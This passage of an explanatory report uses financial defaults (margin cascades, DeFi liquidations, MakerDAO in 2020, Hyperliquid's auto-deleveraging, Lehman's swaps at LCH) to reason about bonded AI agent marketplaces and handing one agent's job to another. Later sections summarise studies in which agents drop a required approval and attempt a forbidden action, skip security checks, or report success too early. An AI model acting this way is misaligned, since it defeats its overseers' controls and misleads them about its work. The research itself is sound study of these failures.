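The hub has a good reason to ask for the money. If jobs fail independently, a deployer with a 10% failure rate has a 26% chance of failing at two or more of its ten jobs, up from 9% when its failure rate was 5%. Two failures would cost more than the original $500 bond. Doubling the bond to $1,000 reduces the chance of an uncovered loss to 7%.

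The higher bonds nevertheless cause failures of their own:

1. Fifteen deployers cannot find another $500 that day. The hub suspends their agents, and 150 jobs stop unfinished. A's deployer is one of the fifteen, so C is left with half its code.
2. Some of the unfinished work was for other agents, which needed it for their own jobs. Forty of these agents, each with a different deployer, miss a deadline.
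3. The hub counts each missed deadline as a failure. This adds $10 per job to the deployer's bond, or $100 in total, even though its agent did nothing wrong.
4. Four of these forty deployers cannot pay, so another 40 jobs stop.

Suspending fifteen deployers has led to four more suspensions, so k is 4/15, or about 0.27. If later rounds follow the same pattern, the hub will suspend about 20 deployers and stop about 200 jobs, a fifth of the work under way. If eight instead of four of the forty deployers could not pay, k would double and the total would reach about 32 deployers.

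The proportions in this example are guesses, and the example shows only how a cascade could happen. In a related simulation, Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether a bond of fixed size could pay all the claims from sixteen simultaneous failures. They did not test what happens when a hub raises many bonds at once.

### Lost work instead of falling prices

In financial markets, a forced sale can hurt any firm that holds the same asset, even one that has never dealt with the seller. In the agent example, stress instead passes from an agent that stops to the agents waiting for its work. The hub's users first lose working capacity, and prices need not fall if the bonds are in dollars or reliable stablecoins.

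If deployers post bonds in a volatile token and the token loses 20% of its value, a $500 bond is worth $400, and the hub must ask for another $100 even though no agent has become less reliable. If the hub then sells the bonds of deployers that cannot pay, the token's price may fall further, as crypto prices did when lenders' programs sold collateral in March 2020.

Money can stop the agent cascade early. The first fifteen deployers need only $7,500 between them, and a lender that supplied it on Monday would keep all 150 jobs going. But it would be lending to deployers whose agents had just become riskier. A surety that had posted bonds for many of the sixty deployers would also face demands for all of them on the same day. Money is less useful once clients have to find replacements for the suspended agents.

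A deployer may be able to switch to another AI model within minutes, which is an advantage over a fund that needs to sell its assets. But the hub might not lower the bond, because the agent would have no record with the new model. If all sixty deployers switched to the same alternative, they would still be exposed to a single fault.

The hub could adapt the remedies for margin. With a minimum bond of $80 per job, the sixty deployers would have to find $200 each on Monday instead of $500, but all 100 deployers would have to lock up another $300 each in normal times. The hub could instead require larger bonds from the start when many agents depend on the same model, much as clearinghouses charge extra margin for concentrated positions. It could also tell deployers in advance what they would owe if their model's failure rate doubled, so they could keep the money ready.

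If the higher bond applied only to new jobs, all existing work could continue, but the clients for that work would face the 26% risk of an uncovered loss. A hub could reduce that risk without demanding more collateral by having people check the spreadsheets that the faulty model had read.

The hub could also stop counting a missed deadline as a failure when the agent was waiting for someone else's work. In the example, this would prevent the second round of suspensions without requiring anyone to post more money. The forty jobs would still be late. The hub would also need evidence of what caused each delay, because any deployer that missed a deadline would have a reason to blame another agent.

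## MakerDAO in 2020 and Hyperliquid in 2025: automatic collateral sales without a clearinghouse

The hub in that example can identify its deployers, so it can suspend those that don't pay. Lending programs on public blockchains lend billions of dollars to borrowers they can't identify or sue. These programs are part of decentralized finance (DeFi), in which smart contracts do much of the work of banks and exchanges. Aave, the largest lending program, had about $6 billion in loans on Ethereum in 2024. A bank can rely on a borrower's credit history and fear of a lawsuit, as Chiu and Danisman (2026) explain in *DeFi Lending*, but Aave can rely only on collateral, so every borrower must lock up collateral worth more than the loan.

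### One loan, from opening to liquidation

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*, work through a loan secured by ETH.

1. ETH trades at $3,500. A borrower deposits 3 ETH, worth $10,500, in a smart contract.
2. The contract lets the borrower owe up to 80% of the collateral's value. The borrower takes the full $8,400 in stablecoins.
3. ETH falls to $3,300. A price feed, which is a service that reports market prices to the blockchain (also called an oracle), sends the contract the new price. The collateral is now worth $9,900 and the limit is $7,920, which is less than the debt.
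4. Any program may now repay up to half of the debt and take ETH worth 10% more than it repays. One repays $4,200, receives 1.4 ETH worth $4,620, and makes $420.

The contract decides whether to allow step 4 by calculating a health factor:

health factor = value of collateral × liquidation threshold / debt

Here the threshold is 0.8, and the fall in price lowers the health factor from 1 to 0.94. After the liquidation, the borrower has 1.6 ETH, worth $5,280, and owes $4,200, which brings the health factor back to just above 1. The lenders have lost nothing, and no one had to find the borrower.

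The program that repays the debt, called a liquidator, can do so with a flash loan instead of its own money. If it doesn't repay the loan within the same blockchain transaction, the whole transaction fails. Qin and colleagues counted 623 flash loans used for liquidations, worth $484 million in total.

The borrower pays the liquidator's bonus, and the rules can make the borrower pay more than necessary. If ETH had fallen only to $3,450, repaying $1,000 would have restored the health factor to 1 and cost the borrower $100. A liquidator could still have repaid $4,200 and taken the full $420 bonus.

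The bonus can also hurt lenders. Each dollar a liquidator repays removes $1.10 of collateral, so liquidation makes the loan safer only if the collateral is worth more than 1.1 times the debt. Suppose ETH drops to $2,950 before anyone liquidates the loan. The collateral is worth $8,850, more than the $8,400 debt, but liquidators would take all of it after repaying $8,045, leaving the lenders $355 short. *Toxic Liquidation Spirals* (2022) examines this problem in a November 2022 episode that left Aave with $1.78 million of bad debt.

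### The parts and their clearinghouse counterparts

| DeFi lending | Clearinghouse | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed | Daily valuation of contracts | The program acts on a new price within seconds |
| Collateral | Initial margin | The collateral must cover the whole loan |
| Liquidators | Auction of a failed member's contracts | Anyone may take part, and no one has to |
| Insurance fund | Default fund | The money often comes from holders of the platform's own token |

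The difference in collateral mainly affects cost. In the wheat trade, $1,500 of margin supported a $20,000 contract because the clearinghouse was exposed only to changes in the price. A DeFi borrower receives the money and could disappear with it, so the collateral has to cover the whole loan.

Aave's insurance fund consists of Aave tokens that holders have locked up in return for fees. Aave can take up to 30% of these tokens to cover bad debt and, if that is not enough, issue new ones. A token's price is likely to fall when its platform is in trouble, so this protection may be worth least when Aave needs it.

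### How often liquidation works

Qin and colleagues studied 28,138 liquidations on Aave, Compound, dYdX and MakerDAO over two years to April 2021. Liquidators bought collateral worth $807 million and made $63.6 million, or about 8%. Very few loans were left without enough collateral, though this count excluded MakerDAO. At the end of the period, the collateral behind such loans was worth about $25,000 on the newer version of Aave and $27,000 on Compound. dYdX had none, apparently because an insurance fund had covered them.

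Aave did even better in 2024. Chiu and Danisman report no bad debt on its main version on Ethereum, while 0.59% of loans at five large US banks and 0.65% at five Canadian ones were non-performing. The comparison is skewed in Aave's favor because banks also lend without collateral to people who need the money. Aave's borrowers also bear losses that its lenders avoid. Chiu and Danisman estimate that liquidation costs borrowers 10 to 30% of the value liquidated, including gains they miss if prices recover.

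Liquidators still had a reason to act during the record crash of October 10, 2025. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) identified 2,986 liquidation transactions that day, and none of the liquidators it analyzed lost money overall.

### MakerDAO runs out of bidders

MakerDAO issues a stablecoin, Dai, to borrowers who lock up collateral. A borrower using ETH had to lock up at least $150 worth for every 100 Dai. At the time of *Making Maker* (2020), MakerDAO's report for March of that year, about 83 million Dai existed, and ETH backed 90% of it.

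MakerDAO sold collateral by auction instead of offering a fixed bonus. Bidders first competed by offering more Dai for a batch of ETH. Once a bid covered the debt, they competed by accepting less ETH, and the borrower kept the rest. An auction like this gives the borrower a fair price only if several bidders take part, but Qin and colleagues found an average of two bidders per auction.

On March 12 and 13, 2020, ETH lost more than half its value. According to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), Ethereum was so heavily used that fees rose sharply and transactions stalled or failed, and borrowers struggled to add collateral in time. MakerDAO put the collateral of about 1,200 borrowers up for sale in 4,447 auctions, but only about four operators were running bidding programs. The Maker Foundation, the non-profit that supported MakerDAO, couldn't bid for several hours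 because its program had technical problems. Another operator ran out of Dai, which had become so scarce that it traded as high as $1.13. The other two submitted many near-zero bids, some of which won because no one outbid them.

Suppose a borrower owes 4,000 Dai on a batch of 50 ETH worth $6,000. In a competitive auction, the winner repays the 4,000 Dai and the borrower gets back ETH worth up to $2,000. In a zero-bid auction, the winner pays nothing for the $6,000 of ETH, the borrower gets nothing back, and MakerDAO has 4,000 Dai in circulation with no collateral behind it. ForkLog, citing the research company Whiterabbit, reported 1,462 zero-bid auctions, with losses of $8.3 million.

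MakerDAO was left about 5.4 million Dai short and covered this by creating and auctioning new MKR, the token whose holders govern the system. By March 29, it had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, or about 253 Dai each. Existing holders bore the cost, because each of their tokens now represented a smaller share of MakerDAO. How much of the money came from outsiders is less clear. The Block's *The Maker Foundation appears to be winning MKR auctions* (2020) reported that the foundation seemed to have won all of the first 33 auctions. The foundation said it had given some bidders technical help.

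MKR holders then raised the maximum batch from 50 to 500 ETH and gave bidders more time, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* With larger batches, bidders had fewer auctions to follow on a congested network. MKR holders also began accepting the stablecoin USDC as collateral, since its price would not fall with ETH's.

### How an exchange closes winning positions

Hyperliquid is a crypto exchange that runs on its own blockchain. Its users mainly trade perpetual futures, which are contracts on a price with no end date. Long positions gain when the price rises, and short positions gain when it falls. As at a clearinghouse, every long position has a matching short one.

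Traders can take positions much larger than their collateral. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who uses $1,000 to support a $10,000 long position. Suppose the exchange tries to close the position after the price falls 9%, when $100 of collateral remains. If the price is down 12% by the time the exchange finds a buyer, the trader has lost $1,200 and the account is $200 short.

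Hyperliquid first tries to sell such a position on the open market. If this fails and the trader's collateral drops below two thirds of the required minimum, a vault funded by depositors takes over the position. If an account still goes negative, Hyperliquid uses auto-deleveraging, which closes winning traders' positions against the loser's. In the example, it would close short positions totalling 100 coins.

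The closing price determines who bears the $200. BitMEX, an older exchange, closes positions at the price where the loser's collateral runs out, here $90. The winner receives $1,000 instead of $1,200, and the exchange has no shortfall. Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging* specifies the previous mark price. The mark price is the exchange's own estimate of a fair price. Winners keep their collateral and most of their gains but lose the position and any profit it would have made later.

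Hyperliquid ranks the winners by

(current price / entry price) × (size of position / value of account)

and closes the highest-ranked positions first. If two traders have equal positions of $50,000 and the same percentage gain, but one has $10,000 in its account and the other has $50,000, the first scores five times as high. As published, the price ratio suits long positions, and Hyperliquid presumably inverts it for short ones.

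Some clearinghouses have a similar last resort, in which they reduce the gains they owe to members. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) explains that crypto exchanges act immediately instead of settling losses afterwards because their customers are pseudonymous and can withdraw money at any hour. A delay could therefore start a run.

### October 10, 2025

On October 10, 2025, Bitcoin fell from $123,000 to $102,000 within three hours. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions, a record, according to CoinMarketMan's *When One Liquidation Triggers a Thousand* (2026). Hyperliquid accounted for $10.3 billion of this. Traders there lost $1.23 billion of their own money, while the $10.3 billion counts the full size of positions they had opened with little collateral. Hyperliquid's co-founder Jeff Yan accused some other exchanges of greatly under-reporting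 liquidations, so the worldwide total may be too low.

Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging repeatedly over about 12 minutes, closing about $2.1 billion of positions. Its public records show 34,983 forced trades affecting 19,337 accounts. Prices had fallen, so most of the winning positions were short. Binance and other exchanges also closed winning positions, but they don't publish enough data for outsiders to check each decision.

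### Did Hyperliquid take more than it needed?

Chitra estimates that losing accounts had a total shortfall of about $100 million and that Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more profit from winners than it needed to cover it. An earlier version of his study put the excess at about $650 million. Critics pointed out that it assumed the exchange could take winners' collateral, when auto-deleveraging affects only their profits. The revised study corrects this.

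Yan rejected the original claim, arguing that the forced closings made users hundreds of millions of dollars because they closed short positions at good prices (Protos, *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report*). *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. It cites an analysis of blockchain records which found that the closed shorts were profitable in hindsight, because Hyperliquid had closed them near the low. Results varied between traders, however.

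Both sides could be right, since Chitra measures what Hyperliquid took at the time and Yan refers to later price moves. A rebound is also poor compensation for a trader who had shorted to protect coins held elsewhere, because once Hyperliquid closed the short, the trader was exposed to any further fall.

Chitra and colleagues replayed the event as 16 rounds of forced closing and found that their best alternative rule would have reduced the excess to about $3 million. The replay used the same market prices for every rule, so it could not show how different closings would have affected later ones. Chitra runs Gauntlet, a crypto risk-management firm, and some of Hyperliquid's supporters accused him of bias because of investments in its competitors.

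Campbell and colleagues instead asked which positions the exchange should close to best protect itself from future losses. They would start with the account that has the largest position relative to its own money. If three accounts hold positions of 10, 5 and 2 times their own money, the exchange would reduce the first until it reached 5, then reduce the first two together. Hyperliquid tended to close out accounts completely, with little regard for this ratio. In the first wave, it achieved about a third of the possible reduction in risk, while the simpler of two alternative rules achieved 90%. But the expected future loss under the best rule was only 1.3% lower than under Hyperliquid's, so the choice of rule affected which traders lost their positions more than it affected the exchange's safety.

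The forced sales may also have contributed less to the crash than they seemed to. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, estimates that each forced sale triggered only 0.1 to 0.2 others on average. With these values, the formula for repeated margin calls gives total sales 11 to 25% larger than the initial sales. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* attributes more of the crash to forced closings, describing a spiral driven by high leverage and auto-deleveraging.

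### After the crash

Trading on Hyperliquid recovered only partly. Lim (2026), in *Two-Regime Liquidity Recovery After a Perpetual Futures Liquidation Cascade*, studied five contracts for 23 days. The gap between buying and selling prices nearly returned to normal, but on four of the contracts the amount available to trade at the best prices stayed at 66 to 79% of its earlier level. A large forced sale would therefore have moved prices further than before.

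Some markets on Hyperliquid have since added another buyer of last resort. Trade XYZ runs several of these markets, and its *Liquidation Mechanics* describes a program that takes over failing positions and should make forced closing of winning positions much less likely. The program covers only contracts for which traders can pool their collateral.

Large liquidations continued in 2026. Exchanges liquidated more than $2.5 billion of positions on January 30. In early December, Bitcoin fell 14% in a day in another crash, and liquidations reached $2.64 billion across 309,494 traders, according to EconoTimes' *Leveraged Crypto Liquidations Reach $2.64 Billion in 24 Hours* (2026). That was about a seventh of the October 2025 total.

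### When the price is wrong

False prices can also trigger automatic liquidation. In November 2020, the lending platform Compound received an abnormal price for Dai, which made many loans eligible for liquidation. Qin and colleagues found that liquidators made $8.38 million from the episode.

A similar failure hit Hyperliquid in July 2026, in a Trade XYZ contract that tracks shares in the chipmaker SK Hynix. Allium Research's *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes* (2026) shows the reported price falling from $1,131.40 to $890.14 within a minute. Liquidations began less than three seconds after the faulty price reached the contract, according to Nexus Mutual's *xyz:SKHYNIX Flash Crash on Hyperliquid*. The liquidations closed $57.4 million of positions in 960 accounts, whose owners lost about $17.3 million. Hyperliquid also closed out about 100 winning accounts. The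 share price returned to normal within about two minutes, but the positions had already been closed.

As a safeguard, the contract used the median of three figures as its mark price, which reduced an error of about 30% to 18.7%, according to Galaxy. Waiting a few minutes to confirm the price would have prevented most of the damage, but in a real crash the same delay could leave losing accounts with no collateral.

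People can also override the program. In March 2025, an attacker's position in a small token called JELLYJELLY threatened Hyperliquid's vault with a large loss. The validators, who run the exchange's blockchain, ended trading in the token and chose the closing price themselves, according to Blockworks' *A perp too far*. The vault made $700,000 instead of taking the loss. Traditional exchanges have intervened too. The London Metal Exchange, for example, cancelled nickel trades in March 2022, as Campbell and colleagues note.

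### What this means for agents

Software can enforce a debt between strangers if both the debt and the collateral are on the ledger and have a price. The $100 that A owes B for data meets these conditions, provided A's deployer has crypto to lock up. A program could then pay B without identifying either deployer.

A would have more to spend if its deployer sold the collateral instead of borrowing against it. Suppose the deployer owns $150 of ETH. It could borrow $100 against the ETH, or sell it for $150 and owe nothing. Borrowing makes sense if the deployer wants to keep the ETH, for example because it expects the price to rise. Chiu and Danisman found that many Aave users borrow to buy more of the asset they have pledged, which increases their bet on its price. To borrow the $270 they need to pay each other in full, A, B and C would have to lock up more than $270 of collateral.

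A's promise to finish C's code meets neither condition. A's deployer could still post a bond, but an evaluator's verdict on the code would then replace the price feed. A mistaken verdict could make an honest deployer lose its bond as quickly as the false SK Hynix price made traders lose their positions.

A hub would at least have more time to check. Lenders need to sell ETH quickly because its price may keep falling, but a bond posted in dollars will be worth the same next week. The hub could freeze A's bond, ask a second evaluator to test the code, and hear from A's deployer before taking any of the money.

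Forced closing has no useful equivalent for tasks. Hyperliquid can close a winner's position against a loser's because the two are equal and opposite, and the winner is still paid. If A's unfinished job were cancelled, C would get a refund but still wouldn't have the code.

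## Lehman's swaps in 2008: handing a failed party's obligations to others

A hub could find another agent to finish the code instead of giving C a refund. Derivatives clearinghouses do something similar when a member fails. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, the London clearinghouse LCH had to find other banks to take over $9 trillion of Lehman's interest-rate swaps.

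### Hedge first, then auction

In an interest-rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate of interest and the other pays a rate that follows the market. Both calculate their payments on an agreed sum that never changes hands. The $9 trillion figure for Lehman's swaps is the total of these sums, so it is far more than Lehman owed. The swaps were in SwapClear, LCH's service for swaps between large banks. LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008) reports 66,390 of them in five currencies.

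LCH declared Lehman in default at 9:15 a.m. on Monday, September 15, and cut off its access, according to the journalist de Terán (2008). By 9:40, six traders on loan from member banks had started to hedge Lehman's swaps by making new trades that would gain when the old ones lost. Suppose Lehman's swaps would lose $5 million for every hundredth of a percentage point that interest rates rose. If LCH added swaps that would gain $4.9 million from the same rise, the net loss would be only $100,000. LCH.Clearnet (2008) announced that by September 23, LCH's exposure across all of Lehman's business had fallen by more than 90%.

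Hedging gave LCH time to organize auctions and reduced the risk bidders would take on. Between September 24 and October 3, LCH auctioned one portfolio for each currency to the other SwapClear members. LCH.Clearnet's *SwapClear* (2009), a presentation to the European Central Bank, notes that each portfolio's value was transferred with it. For example, if a hedged portfolio is likely to cost its holder $100 million, the winning bank receives $100 million plus the fee it bid for taking on the risk and the work. If the lowest fee bid is $5 million, LCH takes that fee from Lehman's initial margin.

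The whole process used 35% of that margin, or about $700 million based on the $2 billion total given in CCP Global's *The Lehman Case*. LCH did not use the default fund.

LCH and its trade association have an interest in presenting this as a success, but a regulator's account agrees. *Central Clearing and Resolution* (Cunliffe, 2018), a speech by a deputy governor of the Bank of England, compares the three weeks at LCH with what happened to Lehman's uncleared derivatives, whose counterparties claimed $51 billion and waited four years for the first payments. The comparison makes clearing look somewhat better than it is, because clearinghouses accept only contracts that are relatively easy to value and transfer. Other clearinghouses also closed or transferred Lehman's positions within weeks, and only one, in Hong Kong, lost money (about $20 million). An auction at Nasdaq Clearing in 2018 went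 less well.

### Moving the clients

Lehman also held positions for clients, which LCH wanted to transfer intact to other members. Those it moved in 2008 were in markets other than SwapClear, such as metals futures, and they caused more trouble than the swaps. CCP Global lists the transfer of client positions among SwapClear's steps, but SwapClear did not open to banks' clients until December 2009, according to LCH.Clearnet (2009).

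According to De Terán, the main problem was that Lehman had mixed some clients' positions with its own, so LCH could not tell which to transfer and which to sell. Lehman's traders did not answer their phones. On Monday night, LCH's staff got access to piles of coded printouts, but they needed digital records and the information to decode them. They got usable data on Tuesday, through a Lehman company in New York that was still operating, after losing about 36 hours. The transfers began on Wednesday. Global Custodian's *LCH.Clearnet Greatly Lowers Lehman Risk Exposure* reports that LCH soon completed the vast majority of clients' requests. The European clearinghouse Eurex Clearing had moved 99% of its Lehman customers' positions by that Friday, according to The Trade.

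Even with the right records, LCH had to choose the order of the transfers, because it held collateral only against Lehman's net position. Suppose one client had bought 100 contracts and another had sold 80 of the same kind. LCH would have collateral for only the net 20. If it moved the seller first, that collateral would have to cover the buyer's full 100. LCH's risk staff therefore approved each transfer and sometimes scheduled several together.

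LCH's chief executive, Roger Liddell, told de Terán that LCH probably had time for this only because Lehman's business covered so many markets, which let LCH shift spare collateral to where it was needed. Otherwise LCH would have closed everything, and many clients would have lost their hedges.

### Four conditions, and C's code

LCH's success with the swaps depended on four conditions, most of which C's half-finished code does not meet.

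Lehman's swaps were standard contracts, each defined by a few facts such as the currency, amount, rates and dates, so another bank could do exactly what Lehman had promised. The agreement for C's code probably leaves more open, and A and C may have settled some details in conversation as the work went on.

LCH also had a complete record of the swaps, because it was a party to every one. The missing 36 hours show what can happen when the failed firm has the only usable record. C may have all the files that A changed, but they do not show which approaches A tried and abandoned, or why.

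The bidders were prepared to take on Lehman's swaps. According to the 2009 presentation, each SwapClear dealer needed at least $1 trillion of swaps and $5 billion of capital, and had to take part if another member defaulted. As a last resort, LCH could force its members to take any swaps it had not sold. Members had rehearsed the process but never used it. CPMI-IOSCO's *Central counterparty default management auctions* (2020) recommends similar preparation in normal times, because an auction needs active bidders and can strain their staff.

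Coding agents might take over faster, since many of them could start within minutes. But a replacement needs access to C's files, and forcing an unwilling agent to do the job would be a poor way to get good code, whereas a bank's payment is worth the same even if the bank is reluctant.

Finally, the banks could price the swaps without learning anything about Lehman's work. An agent bidding to finish C's code has to read it first. Suppose it would charge $70 to continue A's work if that work is sound and $150 to start again. If it cannot tell whether the work is sound, it will ask for close to $150. Five bidders inspecting the code would all do the same work, so the hub might do better to pay for one inspection and give all of them the results.

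A hub would also need to decide when A had failed. LCH could see that Lehman would not meet its margin calls. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep answering in the correct format while the quality of their work declines. A hub that waited for such an agent to stop responding might never replace it, while one that acted after a single bad answer would replace many healthy agents.

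### What it costs to take over unfinished code

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much work a replacement has to repeat. They gave an AI agent 75 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs and requests with tests to check each solution. They interrupted the agent at up to three points: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. This produced 181 handoffs.

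Three successor models then took over from each point under four conditions. They always received the same files and the original task. One condition gave them nothing else, and the other three each added one item: the full log of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or a note with fixed fields. The experiment had 2,172 runs.

These are the median results when the successor used the same model, Qwen, as the first agent. An event is an action by the agent or a response from one of its tools.

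| What the successor received | Events | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 46.4% |
| Files and full log | 41 | 52.5% |
| Files and summary | 53 | 51.4% |
| Files and fixed-field note | 55 | 50.8% |

Across the three models, a log or note reduced the median number of events by 20 to 59% and the amount of text the successor had to process by 42 to 63%. The full log reduced events the most, but the successor typically had to start by reading 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of note. If the successor belonged to a competitor, it could also learn from the full log how A works.

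The improvement in solved problems was smaller, and with notes it was statistically significant for only one of the three successors. The success rates in the table are also inflated, because the code already worked at a third of the handoffs and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. Successors with files alone completed 13.6 to 23.6% of the 110 handoffs with work still to do, depending on the model. With the best form of record for each model, they still completed only 23.6 to 28.2%.

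These were fairly small open models, and stronger agents would probably finish more. The saving in effort is therefore the more useful result for a hub. It gives bidders a reason to charge less when a good record exists, but completion is still too uncertain for a hub to guarantee cheaply.

### Finishing only what remains

Some work is dangerous to repeat when one agent takes over from another. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The agent selects an invoice, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through before another agent takes over. If the second agent starts again, it could pay twice. It must also keep to the invoice the user confirmed, and it still has to send the receipt.

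Their method deals with this in three steps:

1. Before the successor proposes anything, the system records the choices that are settled, the actions already taken, and the duties still open. The successor cannot change this record.
2. The successor plans all of the remaining work. It tries out the plan on a copy of the system where possible.
3. The system compares the plan with the record and rejects it if it repeats a payment or omits a duty. It then carries out the plan and accepts the job as finished only when real receipts confirm each step.

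Deng and colleagues tested handoffs from a cheap model to a stronger one on five sets of tasks, including customer service for shops and airlines. With two pairs of OpenAI models, the handoffs matched the strong model's accuracy at 34.6% and 22.0% of the cost of using it throughout. Much of the saving comes from using the cheap model for the early work, and that would help C little after A has failed.

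Another of their comparisons is closer to C's problem. The stronger model completed 58.9% of tasks on average when it took over directly, 62.1% when it was also given the record, and 70.8% with the full method. Most of the gain therefore came from making the successor plan all the remaining work and checking that plan before the successor acted.

The method depends on a complete record. An audit found that the record included 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks still required. Later checks caught four of the six omissions, but in the other two cases the agent reported success too early. A missing duty would be harder to notice in C's code, where A might have promised it in a passing remark.

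### When requirements turn into suggestions

A record can also mention a restriction but weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which an agent must not act until someone gives approval. In one, the agent has to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline, but the required security review has not approved it. One AI model correctly identifies the missing approval. A second writes a handoff that treats the approval as a formality to complete later. A third, which sees the handoff but not the full policy, acknowledges the problem but tries to send the summary anyway.

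The main experiment covered 1,296 such cases, and the first model had identified the restriction correctly in all of them. The restriction always kept its force when the handoff passed it on directly. When the handoff left the unresolved approval for someone later in the chain, the restriction lost its force in 76.7% of cases, and the last model attempted the forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarizing weakened the restriction in 97.2% of cases but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9%.

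The percentages show that a correct finding at the start does not guarantee a usable instruction at the end. They do not estimate how often this happens in real work, because Sun and colleagues designed these conditions to stress-test the restriction, and the last model had instructions not to stop for mere warnings.

Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and added four facts to each: that the agent must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The share of runs with a forbidden action fell from 85.2% to zero. Instead telling the last model to check its authorization reduced the share to 1.6%, but the next agent would still receive the damaged handoff.

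Agents can also skip required checks when they work around a failure by themselves. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents recovering from a failed step sometimes left out security checks that the original procedure required, often while still completing the task. C should therefore ask a replacement for evidence of the checks as well as working code.

### Consent and sureties

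In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a party to a contract can usually have someone else perform a routine duty, such as paying money or delivering wheat. It needs the other side's consent if the duty depends on its own skill or on personal trust, as a portrait painter's or a lawyer's does. Unless the other side releases it, the original party remains liable if the substitute fails to perform.

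If C chose A to write its code because A was the cheapest of twenty similar agents, a substitute is probably acceptable. If C chose A for its record in medical software and gave it confidential files, C could reasonably refuse a substitute. A hub could settle this in its rulebook by having deployers agree in advance to accept substitutes from an approved list. A's deployer should remain liable for any extra cost, since otherwise it could abandon an unprofitable job without paying anything.

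Construction sureties have long dealt with unfinished work. A surety guarantees the client that a builder will perform. If the builder defaults, the surety can typically finish the job itself, hire a replacement, or pay the client, up to the limit of the bond. Suppose a builder abandons a house when the client has yet to pay $400,000 of the price, and the lowest bid to finish it is $550,000. The surety can bring in that bidder and cover the $150,000 difference, then try to recover it from the builder.

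A hub could have the same options for C's code. If finishing it would cost more than the code is worth to C, the hub and C might both prefer a payment. But sureties often investigate for weeks before they choose, and send people to inspect the building. On a $90 job, an investigation like that could easily cost more than the loss. A hub, like a surety, would have an incentive to choose the cheapest replacement, so C would need a right to reject poor work.

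### A record that another agent can use

The swaps, the experiments and the Drift theft suggest what a hub should have on file before A fails. The details here are invented.

| Entry | In the case of C's code |
|---|---|
| The job | C's instructions, the tests the code must pass, the deadline and the unpaid fee |
| Settled choices | C approved the database design on Tuesday |
| Actions already taken | A bought a $20 software licence and sent a notice to C's users, with receipts for both |
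| Work still open | The payment page, and a reply that A promised to one user |
| Restrictions | No live customer data until C's security officer approves; use test data until then |
| Evidence | The latest test run, in which 12 of 40 tests failed, and the fixes A tried |
| Doubts | A never checked the page on a phone |
| Access to cancel | Every login, key and unused payment authorization that A holds, and who can cancel each one |
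| Copies | Where A has stored C's files |
| Software | The AI model and tools that A used |

Cancelling A's access comes first, as it did at LCH, because A's programs might otherwise keep changing the code while the replacement works on it. The replacement should get its own keys, so that C can tell afterwards which agent did what.

The hub should collect these entries as the work proceeds, and from outside systems where possible. If A writes the note itself after running into trouble, the note may be missing or wrong, and RAILS would rank it as a self-report. A firm that runs all its own agents can order them to keep such a record. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that when agents belong to different organizations, no single organization has this control over the whole system, and each depends on shared rules. The hub would have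 to make the record a condition of trading and decide who could read it, since it would contain a good deal of information about both deployers.

### Substitutes built on the same model

A bank that took over Lehman's swaps did not take over its mortgage losses. But a replacement for A may have A's weaknesses if it uses the same AI model. If A failed because the model misreads a certain date format, the replacement will probably misread it too. It may also accept A's mistaken explanation, and a verifier built on the same model may approve the result.

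Suppose agents fail at 10% of jobs. If failures are independent, the first agent and its replacement will both fail in 1% of jobs. But suppose 60% of failures come from a flaw in the shared model that would make any agent using it fail. The replacement then fails in all of those cases and, at the usual 10% rate, in some of the other 40%. That is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64% of the cases it takes over, so both agents fail in 6.4% of jobs.

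Using the same model is less of a problem if A failed for another reason. Chen and colleagues list several, including corrupted context, outdated memory and broken tools. A's deployer could also have gone bankrupt. In such cases, a fresh agent on the same model might do the job well, so the hub should look for the cause before it chooses a replacement. If it can't find the cause, a different model is the safer choice.

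The banks at LCH were not fully independent either. In Davies' *LCH SwapClear and Lehman's*, two SwapClear risk managers recall that several were already in trouble when they bid for Lehman's swaps. The managers worried about having to handle a second default at the same time. If a flaw in a widely used model stopped hundreds of agents at once, a hub would need many replacements that used other models, and these might already be busy.

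A successor can build on the first agent's work even if it runs on a different model. In a larger set of 6,120 runs, KC and Budathoki tested all nine combinations of three models as first agent and successor, including each model paired with itself. In every combination, successors with the full log needed fewer events than those with only the files.

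## The Nasdaq Clearing loss of 2018: who pays when collateral runs out

Lehman's own collateral covered the cost of transferring its swaps to other banks. But in September 2018, Einar Aas, a Norwegian electricity trader, ran out of collateral, and other members of his clearinghouse had to pay €107 million. Aas traded for himself as a direct member of Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm and was the only individual in its commodity market.

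### One day in the electricity market

Aas had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. Weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy pushed them apart, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). On September 10, the gap between the two prices for the following year widened by €5.56 per megawatt-hour. Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018) puts the largest previous daily change since 2011 at €1.60. The clearinghouse had set margin to cover a change of about €4.

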